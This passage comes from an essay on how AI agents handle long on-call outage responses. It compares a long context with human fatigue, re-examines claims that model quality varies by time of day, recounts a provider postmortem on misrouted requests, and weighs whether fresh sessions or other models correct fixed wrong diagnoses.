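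The two conditions differ in more than length, because a model that answers before it has all the instructions must guess the rest, and the guess stays in its context. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models misread what users want rather than losing any ability. A method aimed at that misreading greatly reduced the drop, which supports this explanation. On either account, the result matters for outages because evidence also arrives in pieces. An agent that commits to an explanation after the first alert is in much the same position as a model that answers after the first instruction, and its error would come from premature commitment rather than fatigue.

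*SRE-Marathon* (2026) comes closest to a long night on call. It kept injecting faults into a running system and repeatedly called on agents to respond. One simple agent running on Kimi K2.5 went from about 4 incident reports per call to about 36, while its inspections of the system rose only from 9 to 14. No agent averaged more than 5.3 changes to the system per call at any stage, and almost none repaired many faults.

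These agents may have done worse on later calls because the run was long, or because unrepaired faults had piled up and made the problem harder. Giving a fresh agent the same system in its final state would help separate the two explanations. If the fresh agent did no better, the backlog would explain the decline, not the length of the run.

### A long context compared with lost sleep

A break helps a tired engineer but not an agent with a long context. If both stop work at 03:00 and resume at 11:00, the engineer has slept, still remembers the outage and can think more clearly. The agent's software sends the model the same saved text it would have sent at 03:00, so the model computes its next step from the same input with the same parameters.

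Deleting the text could help the agent immediately, though the agent would lose anything useful in it. The engineer would still be tired at the next outage, whereas an agent can start that one with none of the old text. A language model does not need sleep and has no body clock, and working through the night does not change its parameters unless someone trains it further.

### Whether answers vary by time of day

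A model has no body clock, but it could still give worse answers at some hours because of the service that runs it. Companies run large models on shared servers, and when demand is heavy, a provider could shorten users' text or send requests to a cheaper, compressed version of the model.

In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months in 2025, collecting 6,930 answers. They report that daily and weekly rhythms account for about 20 percent of the variation in the average scores. They suggest server load as the cause but did not test it.

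The evidence for a rhythm is weaker than it sounds. The analysis tested about 88 possible frequencies, each with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck alone, so about four false rhythms would be expected. The paper reports six and describes no correction for testing so many frequencies. None of the six had a 24-hour period, although daily rhythms that differ between weekdays and weekends could explain that.

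The researchers' own figures also leave little variation for a rhythm to explain. Individual scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.260. Averaging ten independent answers divides the spread by the square root of ten, so chance alone would give the averages a spread of 0.082. The six rhythms have a combined power of 0.00139, which the researchers say is 20.3 percent of the variance of the averages. The variance is therefore 0.00686, and its square root, the spread, is 0.083. The averages varied almost exactly as much as they would have if GPT-4o had performed equally well at every hour.

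More recent models also show no clear decline. *GardenBench* (2026) measured a group of models every day from 17 to 31 August 2026. Accuracy moved slightly from day to day, and no model steadily improved or worsened. These were daily averages, so they could hide differences by time of day.

The service running a model does sometimes degrade its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three software faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8 percent of requests when it began on 5 August. A routine change to how the company spread requests among its servers made the fault worse on 29 August, and it affected 16 percent of requests in the worst hour on 31 August.

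Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one user could have a poor session throughout while another noticed nothing. An operator watching an agent struggle through such a session might blame an overlong context. The other two faults affected how the service chose each word. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could discard the most probable next word.

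Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, though outsiders cannot easily check this. The postmortem shows that quality can still depend on when a request is sent, since the share of misrouted requests changed over time. Such faults are also hard to find. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers did not at first connect them with that day's change, which had seemed routine.

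An operator who suspects that the service is at fault can run a fixed set of test problems at different hours. She would need about 200 runs at each hour to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 percent. Sehgal and colleagues had a similar difficulty with Qwen3-8B. Their provider stopped offering the model, and they could not reproduce their earlier results through a replacement service.

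### What a fresh session can and cannot do

A fresh session removes the old hypothesis and the mistakes that followed from it, but the model is the same. If the first agent attributed the outage to a low memory limit because that was the most noticeable abnormality in the logs, a second copy reading the same logs may well do the same.

How often a fresh copy of a model corrects a wrong diagnosis depends on whether the model keeps failing on the same faults, which its accuracy doesn't show. Suppose a model diagnoses 70 percent of faults correctly. If its errors are random, a fresh copy has a 70 percent chance of correcting a wrong diagnosis. But if it always fails on the same 30 percent of faults, a fresh copy will never correct one.

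Real models seem to fall between these extremes. In the IBM team's tests, Gemini 3 Flash diagnosed 89 percent of the faults at least once but only 74 percent in most runs. Starting again would have had some chance of success with the 15 percent that it diagnosed at least once but not in most runs, and probably very little with the 11 percent that it never diagnosed. Starting again probably wouldn't help with SREGym's disk fault either, since the disk was missed in every quiet run.

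Shared errors also limit what an operator can learn from agreement among several copies of a model. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a majority vote among Gemma's answers barely improved its results. If three copies all blame the memory limit, they may all have made the same mistake.

These experiments provide only indirect evidence about agents that are already fixated. To test such agents directly, researchers could save the contexts of agents that had kept a wrong diagnosis despite contrary evidence. They could let some of these agents continue, and give the same evidence without the diagnosis to fresh copies of the model and to a different model. If the fresh copies found the right diagnosis much more often than the agents that continued, the cause would be the earlier text in the context. If only the different model found it, the cause would be what the first model had learned.

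A person who joins an outage response often brings different knowledge as well as a fresh perspective. For example, the engineer who ended Kyle Lexmond's outage had helped build the failing system. A second copy of the same model adds no new knowledge, so an operator who wants an independent second opinion may need a different model or a person.

A new session also needs an account of what has happened so far, or it may repeat a harmful repair. Like a briefing for a human newcomer, the account should list the actions taken and their results but leave out the earlier theory of the cause.
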